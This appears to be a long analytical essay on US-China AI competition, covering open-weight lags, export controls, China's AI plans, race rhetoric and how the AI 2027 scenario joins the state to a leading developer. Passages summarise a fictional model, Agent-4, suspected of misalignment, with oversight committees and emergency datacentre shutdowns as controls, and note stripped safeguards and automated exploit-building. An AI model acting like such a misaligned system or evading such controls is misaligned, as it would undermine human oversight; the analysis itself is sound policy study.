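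Events in the autumn of 2026 provide a better test of whether Chinese laboratories can advance without copying. American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation, and for about two months Chinese developers released fast, cheap models but no flagship. Some commentators concluded that the Chinese laboratories depended on copying. In late October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which 佘 calls the most direct counterexample. Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3's weights came out 95 days after a closed model first reached the same score. For K3.1 Pro the lag was 64 days.

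If Chinese progress depended mainly on distillation, better defences should have lengthened the lag, but it shortened. This is evidence against the strongest version of the accusation, though it comes from a single model. Moonshot could have collected outputs before the defences improved or found a way past them. Distillation may also be one useful source of training data among several. It can bring a follower close to the leader more cheaply than original research, but the follower still needs a model to copy and enough chips to train on the outputs it collects.

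Open-weight releases make copying unnecessary. In *AI 2027*, at least one open-weight model has matched OpenBrain's previous public model by early 2026. In reality, the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese. Raschka puts the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open weights therefore currently do little to help China catch up with the leading American laboratories.

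Open-weight models shorten the time before everyone else gets similar abilities. Users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, and its developer cannot take it back. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test by Epoch AI, the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. A US lead over China does not protect against such attacks, because people outside China can use these models too.

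### How far behind China is

Raschka measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score on an index of benchmarks and counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. The lag was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days, or about three months, on 3 December. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so the increase does not mean that Chinese research slowed down.

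The figure could underestimate or overestimate the gap between the two countries. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If American laboratories hold back their best models for longer than Chinese ones do, the true American lead is greater. But Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot was already selling access to the model on 23 October. Counting from that date reduces the lag at release to 52 days.

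Chinese companies also have closed models. Chris McGuire said in an interview for CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that Kimi K3 was probably the best Chinese model in July, open or closed. But Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models closed. If that continues, measurements of open-weight models will increasingly overstate how far China is behind.

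Other measurements of general ability give a slightly longer lag. Using its own index, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between the best open-weight and closed models in early 2026. *America and China*, a November essay by Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency, puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones.

The gap looks larger in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet available. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) later reported that Kimi did about as well as the Anthropic model on three new simulated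 networks. The Anthropic model was released in June, about five months before Kimi's weights were published.

The difference may arise because developers can tune their models to well-known general benchmarks more easily than to long hacking tasks. The cybersecurity figure is probably more relevant to a government worried about military use. All these estimates are broadly compatible with *AI 2027*, which has DeepCent about six calendar months behind in mid-2026.

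### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic thinks that policy could make the gap much larger. The table compares its two scenarios.

| In 2028 | If Washington tightens restrictions | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| American lead in ability | 12 to 24 calendar months, and growing | A few calendar months |
| Chinese access to American chips | Better enforcement frustrates smuggling and foreign rental | Licensed sales, smuggling and rental all continue |
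| Chinese access to American models | Much less distillation | Continued distillation, and use of American models for AI research |
| World market | Chinese companies compete only in a few autocracies | Cheap Chinese models and datacentres spread, especially in poorer countries |
| Security | The American advantage deters aggression | China's hackers gain access to more critical infrastructure |

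Three groups of policies separate these futures. The first would stop smuggling and remote access and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. The second would clarify in law that distillation attacks are illegal, and help American labs share information about them with each other and with the government. The third would promote exports of American AI, so that other countries do not come to depend on Chinese systems.

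All three would help Anthropic's business. According to Willison, Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5, and only Opus 5.5 scored higher on an independent index when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. A law against distillation would protect Anthropic's main product, and export promotion would enlarge its market.

The weakest part of the paper is its inference that these policies would produce a lead of one to two years. The United States has restricted chip sales since 2022 and has about seven times as much compute as China, but its lead is still measured in months. Anthropic argues that smuggling, rental and distillation have undone much of the restrictions' effect. The policies would produce the longer lead only if these workarounds account for most of China's ability to keep up. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a reason to doubt that distillation matters that much. The remote-access rule will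 test whether rented chips do, but not soon, because Chinese companies can still release models they trained before November.

A lead in model ability might also matter less than the paper's headline suggests. Anthropic itself argues that China could offset slightly weaker models by deploying them faster in its economy and armed forces. In its second scenario, the United States invents the technology first but gains no security advantage from it.

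At the end of 2026, policy is between the two scenarios. Washington has restricted remote access but approved H200 sales. The measured gap between the US and China is closer to the second scenario's.

### The dispute over export controls

The safety argument for export controls is that a longer lead gives the leader time to stop and test a dangerous model without falling behind. Anthropic adds that in a close race, companies release models sooner and governments hesitate to regulate them. Controls seem to slow China down. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories say a shortage of compute is one of their main constraints and blame export controls for it, and they have little reason to exaggerate how well American policy works.

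Whether the leader would use the extra time for safety is much less certain. American companies also race each other, so controls can give them time for caution, but something else has to make them use it that way. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine calendar months behind it, about as close as DeepCent. During the two-month quiet period in 2026 when no Chinese flagship appeared, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Google followed with Gemini 4 Argon. 佘 remarks that the same companies were publicly calling for brakes on frontier AI. They did not visibly slow down while Chinese competition paused, but this is weak evidence because the period was short and work on those models had begun long before.

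Critics argue that export controls push China to build its own chip industry, after which Washington will no longer be able to hold it back by withholding chips. The think tank CNAS (2025) warned that Chinese investment could eventually create an alternative supply chain beyond American control. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls, so it was already seeking independence. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China also lacks the most advanced chipmaking machines and cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

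These figures show that China is far from self-sufficient, but they do not rule out that the controls affect how fast it gets there. Chinese production can rise even as the ratio falls. If Nvidia's output grew 2.5-fold in a year, roughly the recent rate for new AI computing capacity, Huawei could fall from 4% to 2% of it while making 25% more. The Chinese programmes started early, which shows that Beijing wanted independence before 2022, but losing access to American chips may still have given Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy domestic ones.

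How much this matters depends on when superintelligence arrives. If it arrives before 2030, as the shorter forecasts imply, a Chinese supply chain that matures in the 2030s will be too late to affect the race, and export controls are worth their long-term drawbacks. If progress takes decades, Washington may be giving up lasting influence over China's chip supply for a few months' advantage in the 2020s. People who disagree about export controls often disagree about when superintelligence will arrive.

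Another objection is that controls increase distrust and make an agreement harder to reach. In *AI 2027*, the chip shortage leads some Chinese officials to propose action against Taiwan. China also has a strong interest in an arms control treaty because it fears losing, but its approaches to American diplomats fail because Washington would rather extend its lead. Anthropic, by contrast, expects a large American advantage to improve the prospects for safety talks. Both accounts have some merit, since an American lead gives China a reason to want a deal but also gives the United States a reason to refuse one.

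The effect on Beijing is hard to measure because the two governments have many other disputes and outsiders cannot see how much weight Chinese leaders give to chips. The harm to relations with other countries is easier to see. The November rule makes companies in Singapore, Brazil and three other countries apply for licences because of what some buyers might pass on to China. CNAS had already warned in 2025 that traditional partners were growing uneasy about relying on American technology and could look for other suppliers. If they do, Washington will have less control over where the world's AI chips go.

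## How the scenarios model China, and what China is doing

How long an American lead lasts also depends on how hard China tries to close it. *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* both assume that Chinese leaders will come to want superintelligence as much as American leaders do. China's published plans focus mostly on using AI throughout the economy, and specialists disagree about whether this is because China has a different goal or only because it started late.

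### China in the scenarios

In *AI 2027*, the General Secretary of the Chinese Communist Party prefers manufacturing and distrusts software companies, so Chinese AI developers get little state support until mid-2026. Then hawks in the Party warn that China can no longer ignore the race to AGI, and he commits fully to it. He immediately makes the companies share information. Over the next year, the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent and pool their algorithms, data and chips.

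The state also builds a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a giant datacentre and secure housing for the researchers. By mid-2026 the collective is using almost half of China's AI compute, and more than 80% of new chips go to the zone. By February 2027 the zone has 40% of the country's AI compute, and this concentration is China's only advantage in the story.

China's leaders also want an arms control treaty, because they are behind and a treaty would stop the gap from widening. In October 2027, after the public learns that OpenBrain's AI may be misaligned, China joins European and other governments in demanding a pause.

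*Situational Awareness* portrays a more determined rival. Aschenbrenner expected China to compete by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. He thought China could already make good enough chips, and that electricity would limit the largest datacentres more than chips would. China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He compared China to Google, which seemed far behind OpenAI in late 2022 and was a serious competitor a year and a half later. He conceded that the Party might mismanage the effort or stifle AI with regulation, but wanted Americans to plan for a "full-throated Chinese AGI effort".

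Aschenbrenner also dismissed a safety treaty as "fanciful". He argued that governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that a few months' delay could leave them behind forever, so each would be tempted to break the agreement. *AI 2027* starts from the same fear of falling behind but takes the perspective of the country that is losing. The two accounts are compatible, because a government could want a treaty while it is behind and lose interest once a stolen model lets it catch up.

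Both scenarios predict what Chinese leaders will do after they have seen more capable AI, so evidence about their present priorities cannot refute either one. But the same evidence can show whether China has begun to mobilise on the schedule in *AI 2027*.

### What China's plans emphasise

China's main AI programme is "AI Plus", which the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued in August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumer products, public services and government, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. According to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the goal is to integrate AI across 90% of the economy by 2030. This requires cheap, reliable models in many workplaces, and China could succeed without having the world's best model.

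China's five-year plan for 2026–2030, published in March, mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the document. The plan includes very large computing clusters and a promise to "explore" the development of AGI, but the government's 2026 work report, which covers more immediate priorities, does not mention AGI. Johanna Costigan, one of the contributors to *Forum*, concludes that Beijing considers AGI worth researching but is not staking the country's future on it.

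Translation makes these documents harder to interpret. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, literally means "general-purpose artificial intelligence". An official who uses it may mean AGI in the American sense or just a model with many uses.

Chinese policymakers focus much more on robots than on superintelligence. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told Congress that AI in physical machines is a key target for a new $138 billion national venture capital fund. China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Its ageing population makes robots attractive, and it already manufactures many of the batteries, sensors and motors they need. Chan concludes that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will improve many industries, rather than AGI, and that they are competing on efficiency, adoption and physical uses of AI.

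China emphasizes AI adoption but may not be ahead in it. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* found that surveys comparing AI use in the two countries give contradictory results, depending on whom they ask and what they count as use.

### What the companies and the state are doing

Some Chinese executives talk about AGI much as American ones do. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said publicly that he wants to build AGI.

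Chinese AI companies have far less money than American ones. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October, with backing from the internet company Tencent. This would be one of the largest private funding rounds ever for an AI company, but it is only about 2% of what the biggest American technology companies are spending on datacentres this year.

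The Chinese government influences these companies mainly through incentives. In the DigiChina forum, Charles Sun argues that the state makes it profitable for companies to follow its priorities but doesn't tell them which models to build. He describes a proposed 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and energy subsidies that have reportedly halved power costs for some datacentres using Chinese chips. Zhipu AI adapted its models to Huawei's chips because that helps it win public contracts. Under the new plan, leading companies get more freedom to choose their technical methods and partners in state-funded projects.

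The plan does include some central control of compute. Local governments and state companies have spread chips over many small sites, so the government is building a national network that sends work to underused datacentres. The network helps many users share scattered chips, but it is very different from the Tianwan zone, because training a frontier model requires many chips with very fast connections between them.

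At the end of 2026 there is no public sign of a merger like the one in *AI 2027*, where China's leading researchers are by this time moving into one organisation that already has about half of the country's compute. Osawa's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports that three large companies from other parts of the technology industry have started building their own language models. The cloud provider JD Cloud and the chip designer Moore Threads plan a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips and will offer its capacity to other companies, according to Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (2026). Chi and Xu's *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (2026) reports that in December the founder of MiniMax gave his company's new model 50 out of 100 and blamed a shortage of computing power.

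Outsiders might not see a smaller state project. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, points out that Beijing's internal debates are closed, so scholars have to infer its intentions from public statements and successive drafts of rules. Censorship also makes public discussion a poor guide. When *AI 2027* came out, many Chinese-language reports left out DeepCent and the race between the two countries, and others softened the passages on Chinese spying, according to *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*. A secret laboratory with a few per cent of China's chips could escape notice, but a project with half of them would be much harder to hide because well-known companies would suddenly lose chips and staff.

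### The case that China is already racing

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, argues that China is pursuing general intelligence as well as applications. He traces this pursuit to a 2017 national plan that listed general AI models and theory among its research subjects. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new institute for general AI, and in 2023 the city adopted measures to explore new paths to AGI. Shanghai set up its own AGI programme in April 2025. That month, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI.

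Johnson believes that China is pursuing frontier research and adoption together. Adoption brings in money and political support for research, and better models make adoption more valuable. If he is right, China's many programmes to use AI in factories and hospitals are not evidence that it has given up on AGI.

His evidence shows that the Chinese state has been funding AGI research for years. It is less convincing on how high a priority that research is. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by the AI policy publication Transformer, points out that the AI Plus document does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Johnson interprets its passages on AI agents and foundation models, the large models on which companies build applications, as an AGI goal. But a government that only wanted to automate offices and factories would promote the same technologies.

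Much of the state-funded work also takes a different technical approach. According to CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*, leading state institutes are exploring AI that learns by interacting with the physical world and has values set in advance by the Party. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing institute, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI. If he is right, China's investment in robots is also an investment in AGI, and comparing the two countries' language models understates Chinese progress. But these institutes are not close competitors if American companies are right that larger language models will get there.

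Other evidence suggests that the two governments think about AI in similar ways. In the DigiChina forum, Martin Chorzempa compares the five-year plan with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Both governments describe AI as crucial to international competition, want to speed up its development, and support open models. The Chinese plan uses military language about storming "heavily fortified positions". VandeHei reports that both countries believe whichever has the most powerful AI will dominate economically and militarily.

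Xi's statements are more mixed. In July 2026 he addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* (Ma, 2026) took his attendance as a sign that AI had become a pillar of Chinese geopolitical strategy. In the speech he praised open-source development and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). He also urged countries not to overstretch the idea of national security in AI. China would benefit from looser American restrictions whether or not it was racing, so the speech is weak evidence of its intentions.

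People who expect China to race later have a stronger argument than those who think it has already mobilised. A country that wanted superintelligence but lacked chips would behave much as China does now. It would make its models efficient, publish weights to win users and invest in industries where it was already strong. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that China's focus on adoption suits its industrial base, data and workforce. This explains the strategy, but it doesn't show what Chinese leaders would do if they had more chips.

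A larger supply of chips would help answer the question. If Chinese companies and the state used the extra chips mainly for bigger training runs, the shortage had probably held them back. If they used most of them to run existing models in factories and public services, adoption was probably the priority. MiniMax's complaint suggests that at least some companies would train bigger models. Chinese developers are already competing near the frontier, but it is unclear whether the state will concentrate the country's resources behind them.

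### The race as a lobbying argument

American companies have an incentive to tell Washington that China is racing. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

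The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI also called for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China, and both won large contracts in the same period. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Transformer does not show how much of this increase resulted from lobbying. Military officials had their own reasons to want AI, and they were warning about China too.

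Opponents of regulation have also relied heavily on the argument that the US must compete with China. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan and used the rivalry to support every proposal, including faster datacentre construction and looser copyright rules. Abiri found similar arguments in other companies' submissions. Google, citing national security and innovation, wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment.

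These examples show that companies use the race to ask for what they already want. The race may still be real, since a company can profit from a true warning. The race argument is useful to lobbyists partly because it can support almost any policy. Anthropic argues that the United States must restrict chip sales to win, while Nvidia argues that it wins by selling American technology to the world.

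Warnings about losing to China don't always succeed, either. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The House passed the ban as part of a larger bill, but the ban did not become law. *Chinese tech firms deepen open source push amid AI pacing debate* (Chong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 American AI executives were warning that development might have to slow down, while Chinese companies pressed ahead with open models and large-scale deployment. The executives' warnings are hard to explain as part of a simple campaign against regulation, although the largest companies might benefit from rules that burden smaller rivals more.

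Abiri's own argument applies even if the race is real. He says the case for deregulating to win it depends on three false assumptions: that a faster country gets a lasting lead, that safety rules slow companies down a lot, and that the extra speed makes the country safer. On the first, he cites a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. On the second, he argues that clear rules can encourage investment by reducing uncertainty. On the third, he argues that racing without safeguards spreads dangerous abilities to everyone, so each country's attempt to gain an advantage leaves both less secure. He calls this "mutually assured deregulation".

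Believers in a fast takeoff would answer that a lead need not last for years, because even two months could be decisive. For the same reason, even a short delay for testing could lose that lead. Abiri's first two objections are therefore strongest if AI keeps improving at roughly its present pace. His third objection is harder to answer, because winning quickly does not make a country safer if it cannot control the AI it has built.

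Abiri sees similar pressure in Beijing to relax rules. In 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a proposed general licensing requirement for generative AI. But they kept security assessments, required companies to register their algorithms and demanded that AI output respect "core socialist values". American lobbyists who say regulation would put their companies at a disadvantage are therefore comparing those companies with Chinese competitors that also face regulation, much of it stricter about political content.

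### One race or several

Kahl's Foreign Affairs essay *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) divides the competition into several contests: over the best models, computing infrastructure, global influence over technology and standards, and the use of AI in physical systems such as robots and weapons. The United States leads in models and compute. China could still lead in cheap models for the rest of the world and in AI for machines and factories. Kahl expects "asymmetric bipolarity", in which each country is ahead in some areas and neither wins outright. He thinks American sales of advanced chips make this outcome more likely because they give Chinese companies enough computing power to compete in the areas that suit them.

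Kahl's view of several separate contests describes 2026 better than a single race does. The main objection is that a superintelligence, being much better than any engineer, could design better robots and cheaper chips, so the country that had it might overtake its rival in every area. Kahl's argument depends on a lead in models not carrying over easily to other areas, whereas the takeoff scenarios depend on it carrying over within months.

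China's strengths would matter even then, because someone still has to build what a superintelligence designs, and China has abundant electricity, minerals and machinery. VandeHei argues that if China caught up in AI and chips, it could deploy them across society faster than the United States could. So the country with the second-best AI might gain more from it than the leader for some time, and American planners who watch only the best models would be slow to notice this.

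### How a belief in a race could create one

Transformer warns that the American account of a race with China could become self-fulfilling. This can happen even if neither government initially wants to race, because each has to judge the other's intentions from ambiguous actions.

Suppose American officials think there is a 30% chance that Beijing has started an all-out drive for superintelligence. They then learn that China is spending heavily on chip factories, which they think it would certainly do if it were racing and would have a 50% chance of doing if it were not. The spending is twice as likely if China is racing, so the odds double from 3:7 to 6:7, and the officials' estimate rises to 46%. A second, equally ambiguous piece of news would raise it to 63%.

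The officials would be wrong to ignore their own influence on Beijing. If American export controls would have led China to build the factories whether or not it was pursuing superintelligence, the factories are not evidence that it is, and the estimate should stay at 30%. Chinese officials can make the same mistake by taking the export controls as proof that Washington wants permanent dominance, when it may only want to keep American chips out of Chinese weapons. Once either government is worried enough to start a crash programme, the other has real evidence of a race.

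Part of this cycle has already happened. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Washington later restricted chip exports, and Chan says the restrictions pushed China's existing chip programmes "into high gear". He compares the result to the Manhattan Project. China does have a state-led crash programme, but it aims to make chips without foreign help. Those chips could later train a superintelligence, so an American official could reasonably find the programme alarming, even though American policy helped cause it.

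Describing AI as a race can also make it harder to argue for caution. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is only one anecdote, but American advocates of regulation have the same problem when opponents tell them that China will not wait.

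Chinese leaders might mobilise simply because they can see how fast AI is improving, so changing how Americans talk about China would not necessarily prevent a race. In *AI 2027*, progress in AI and the chip shortage both influence the General Secretary's decision to mobilise. People who blame the race on American rhetoric have to show that China would have behaved differently without that rhetoric.

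The clearest sign that China had joined an all-out race would be an order to move chips from competing companies to one state-led project. Another could be that leading researchers from those companies stop publishing and start working for the same employer. Other signs could be a budget and deadline for AGI in the annual work report, or state funding for huge training runs with no commercial purpose. A single large datacentre would be weak evidence, since the planned cluster of 100,000 chips has ordinary commercial uses.

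Restrictions on exporting the best Chinese models would be a weaker sign. China Money Network's *China's Dual Strategy* (2026), which summarises a newspaper opinion column, reports talk in China in July 2026 of limiting foreign access to them. Beijing might do this to protect a military advantage, but companies also close their models to make money.

Even clear evidence that China was mobilising would leave the cause uncertain. Fear of the United States would be the more likely cause if China mobilised soon after new American restrictions, without any major advance in AI. If it mobilised after a striking advance, while Washington was relaxing its controls, it would more likely be responding to the technology itself. The two causes are hard to separate in late 2026, because Washington has restricted Chinese access to foreign datacentres in the same months that AI has improved very quickly.

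## How the scenarios join the state to the leading developer

In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government orders its AI companies to merge. The American government gets a similar result over about a year, mostly by adding terms to a contract with OpenBrain, and never takes ownership of the company. This is soft nationalisation, in which a government controls a company through contracts, security rules and shared management, while the shareholders keep their shares.

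### From customer to co-manager

In *AI 2027*, the Department of Defense starts contracting OpenBrain directly in late 2026. The scenario has it use an "other transaction" agreement, which is exempt from many ordinary procurement rules, and give the contract the top priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill the order before others. These details are tentative guesses, included to make the scenario concrete. No crisis triggers this step. OpenBrain gains a powerful customer, and the department gains help with cyber operations and research. The contract matters mainly because officials later use it to impose security rules and then to claim a share in management.

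By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2 and keeps its full abilities secret from all but about 250 people, not counting Chinese spies. The group consists of 200 OpenBrain employees and 50 government officials. Of the employees, 140 work on making models more capable and 10 work on alignment. The officials include 15 from the White House and 5 from the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body.

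In February the company formally presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Safety Institute. Its leaders believe that only the executive branch could stop them, and that the White House would be displeased to find out about Agent-2 some other way. They worry less about Congress and the courts, which are slow, often defer to the president and don't know what is happening. A friendly White House can also cut red tape, help override state laws and perhaps hold back competitors. Officials learn that the model could give them a critical advantage in cyberwarfare, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities.

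Someone in the cabinet discussions then raises nationalisation. A staffer writes a memo with options that range from business as usual to a full takeover, and the president consults his advisers, who are technology executives. They tell him that a takeover would destroy the source of the gains, so he only adds security requirements to the contract. The advisers have an obvious interest in this answer, but it has some support. Harris and Harris found that most of the energy, defence and security specialists they interviewed, some of them in government, doubted that officials could run such a project well from day to day.

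The new requirements come too late to stop China from stealing Agent-2. After the theft, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. They give the company protection it could not provide for itself, and they also give the government a presence inside it.

In May the contract requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to obtain a security clearance within two months. Most employees get one quickly, but some foreigners, people with suspect political views and people who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs or their access, the last group because they might become whistleblowers. AI already does so much of the work that losing them does the company little harm. The removals only partly succeed as a security measure, because one spy who isn't a Chinese national remains. OpenBrain also loses some of the people most likely to object when Agent-4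 starts to look dangerous.

In July, trailing American companies ask for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but they fail because OpenBrain has good relations with the president. In August the White House realises that AI now dominates AI research and tightens security again. It wiretaps OpenBrain's employees, which exposes the last spy, and orders the company to cut more of its internet connections. The White House and OpenBrain also agree on an emergency shutdown system for datacentres that show suspicious activity. Allied governments know much less. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to British testers before deployment, but it counts only public releases as deployment.

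The largest step follows the leak of the Agent-4 memo in October. The White House now worries that the AI may be misaligned, that a private company is becoming too powerful, and that the public is angry about jobs. It amends the contract to create an Oversight Committee, on which several officials join the company's leaders in managing OpenBrain. It considers replacing the chief executive but backs down after employees protest. The government can now tell the public that it has restrained an out-of-control company, and OpenBrain can keep working with official approval. The committee's first big decision is whether to keep using Agent-4, and its vote differs between the two endings.

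The sequence is plausible partly because nobody has to agree to the final arrangement at the start. Its least convincing part is how little Congress does. By October, a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and many legislators want to stop it. They issue subpoenas, but the story mentions no law on who should control OpenBrain.

### How the government moves rivals' compute to OpenBrain

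In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, a model whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 makes algorithmic research 20 times as fast as it would be with humans alone, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. DeepCent catches up, and the president turns to the datacentres of the other American companies for an advantage that doesn't require going back to Agent-4, the dangerous model.

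The Defense Production Act is a US law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In August, officials consider using it to take the trailing companies' datacentres, but *AI 2027* warns in a footnote that this would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted. So in November the president first bargains with the chief executives, who want to keep some power and trust OpenBrain's safety record less than OpenBrain does. They agree not to sue and to accept token payments for their compute. In return, they and many of their staff join OpenBrain under a new leadership structure. The president then uses the Act to effectively close the five leading competitors' AGI projects and to sell most of their compute to OpenBrain.

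OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. The remaining American chips are spread across small sites, serve critical purposes or are too hard to secure. OpenBrain now has five times as much compute as DeepCent, up from twice as much.

The extra compute could support much more safety work. *AI 2027* suggests that a developer might use 40% of its compute for alignment training instead of 1%. With 20% of the world's compute, OpenBrain would then have 12% left for everything else, barely more than DeepCent's 10%. With 50%, it would have 30% left, three times DeepCent's share.

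By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again, with a progress multiplier of 200 against DeepCent's 150. It has five times the compute, but its research is only a third faster, and some of that difference may come from American cyberattacks, which are slowing the Chinese project. Even so, at these speeds its lead grows by 50 months of ordinary research every calendar month.

The scenario probably makes the merger too easy. OpenBrain absorbs sites that five other companies built, and by December its security can hold off a hostile state. Harris and Harris know of several teams that have studied whether an existing datacentre can be made that secure, and the teams' preliminary answer is no. One defence requires a gap between the servers and the building's walls, so that outsiders cannot read the computers' electromagnetic emissions. Intelligence specialists also told them that the links between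 distant campuses would be too vulnerable. Advanced AI could fix software quickly but could not rebuild datacentres in a month. If these specialists are right, OpenBrain would have to keep its best models off much of the new compute or risk another theft.

Every chief executive in the scenario also cooperates, so no court tests the law. A chief executive who expected to win the race, or who thought the president would misuse the technology, might go to court instead.

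### The projects that Aschenbrenner and Gladstone describe

Aschenbrenner predicted in *The Project*, part IV of *Situational Awareness*, that the mood in Washington would darken around 2026 or 2027 and that some kind of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. The trigger might be a frightening demonstration, such as an AI that helps novices make bioweapons, or the discovery of how deeply China had infiltrated the laboratories. He expected the laboratories and cloud companies to merge more or less "voluntarily" into a joint venture with the government, rather than be literally nationalised. The government would deal with them much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars. Once the danger had passed, companies would develop civilian uses, as Boeing did when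 it built the 707 airliner after its wartime bombers.

He offered this mainly as a prediction, and relied on two precedents for a government that reacts late and then very fast. In early 2020 many American officials were still playing down covid, and within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10% of national income. The atomic bomb project began with an advisory committee that gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000, and became a full-scale effort only in December 1941, more than two years after Einstein's letter to the president. These cases support the prediction of a sudden, expensive response, but they are weaker evidence for a merger, since during the pandemic the government paid several competing companies to develop vaccines and left them separate.

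Harris and Harris give the government a narrower role. They would probably put the project under the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, secure infrastructure and nuclear secrets. Company researchers would do most of the work. Officials would supervise them and closely monitor security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

Their plan splits the funding between private investors and the government because a secure national project would be so expensive. The largest technology companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget, and the project would cost considerably more. Investors would keep paying for more capable models and receive profits from those that were safe to sell. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on AI control, which investors have little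 reason to fund. Congress might pay for everything after a sufficiently alarming incident, but by then it would probably be too late to build a secure project.

| | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Situational Awareness | Harris and Harris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | OpenBrain loses its lead | A frightening demonstration or the discovery of Chinese spying | Preferably none, because secure sites take years to build |
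| Form | An amended contract, then the Defense Production Act | A joint venture or defence contracts | A public-private partnership |
| Who directs the work | A committee of company leaders and officials | A government chain of command | Companies, under government supervision |
| Who pays | OpenBrain, which buys rivals' compute cheaply | Congress, for much of it | Investors for capability, government for security and oversight |

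The plans conflict most over timing. Harris and Harris want secure facilities built before anyone knows whether superintelligence is near, while the governments in the other two accounts act only once they are frightened. The late response is more plausible, but those governments would have to run the project in datacentres designed for ordinary companies.

### Whether one project is better than several

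Supporters of a single project often begin their case with the risk of espionage. Aschenbrenner thinks no private company could withstand a full Chinese effort to steal its models without help from American intelligence agencies. He wants strict vetting, constant monitoring of researchers and physical protection for datacentres. These measures are easier to apply to one organisation than to six.

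Suppose each of six companies has a 10% chance of losing its best model to spies in a given year, and the thefts are independent. The chance that at least one loses its model is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. If all thefts were equally harmful, a merged project would be safer if its own risk were below 47%. But a model six months behind the best is much less useful to a thief, and a merged project would hold the best model, so foreign spies would concentrate on it.

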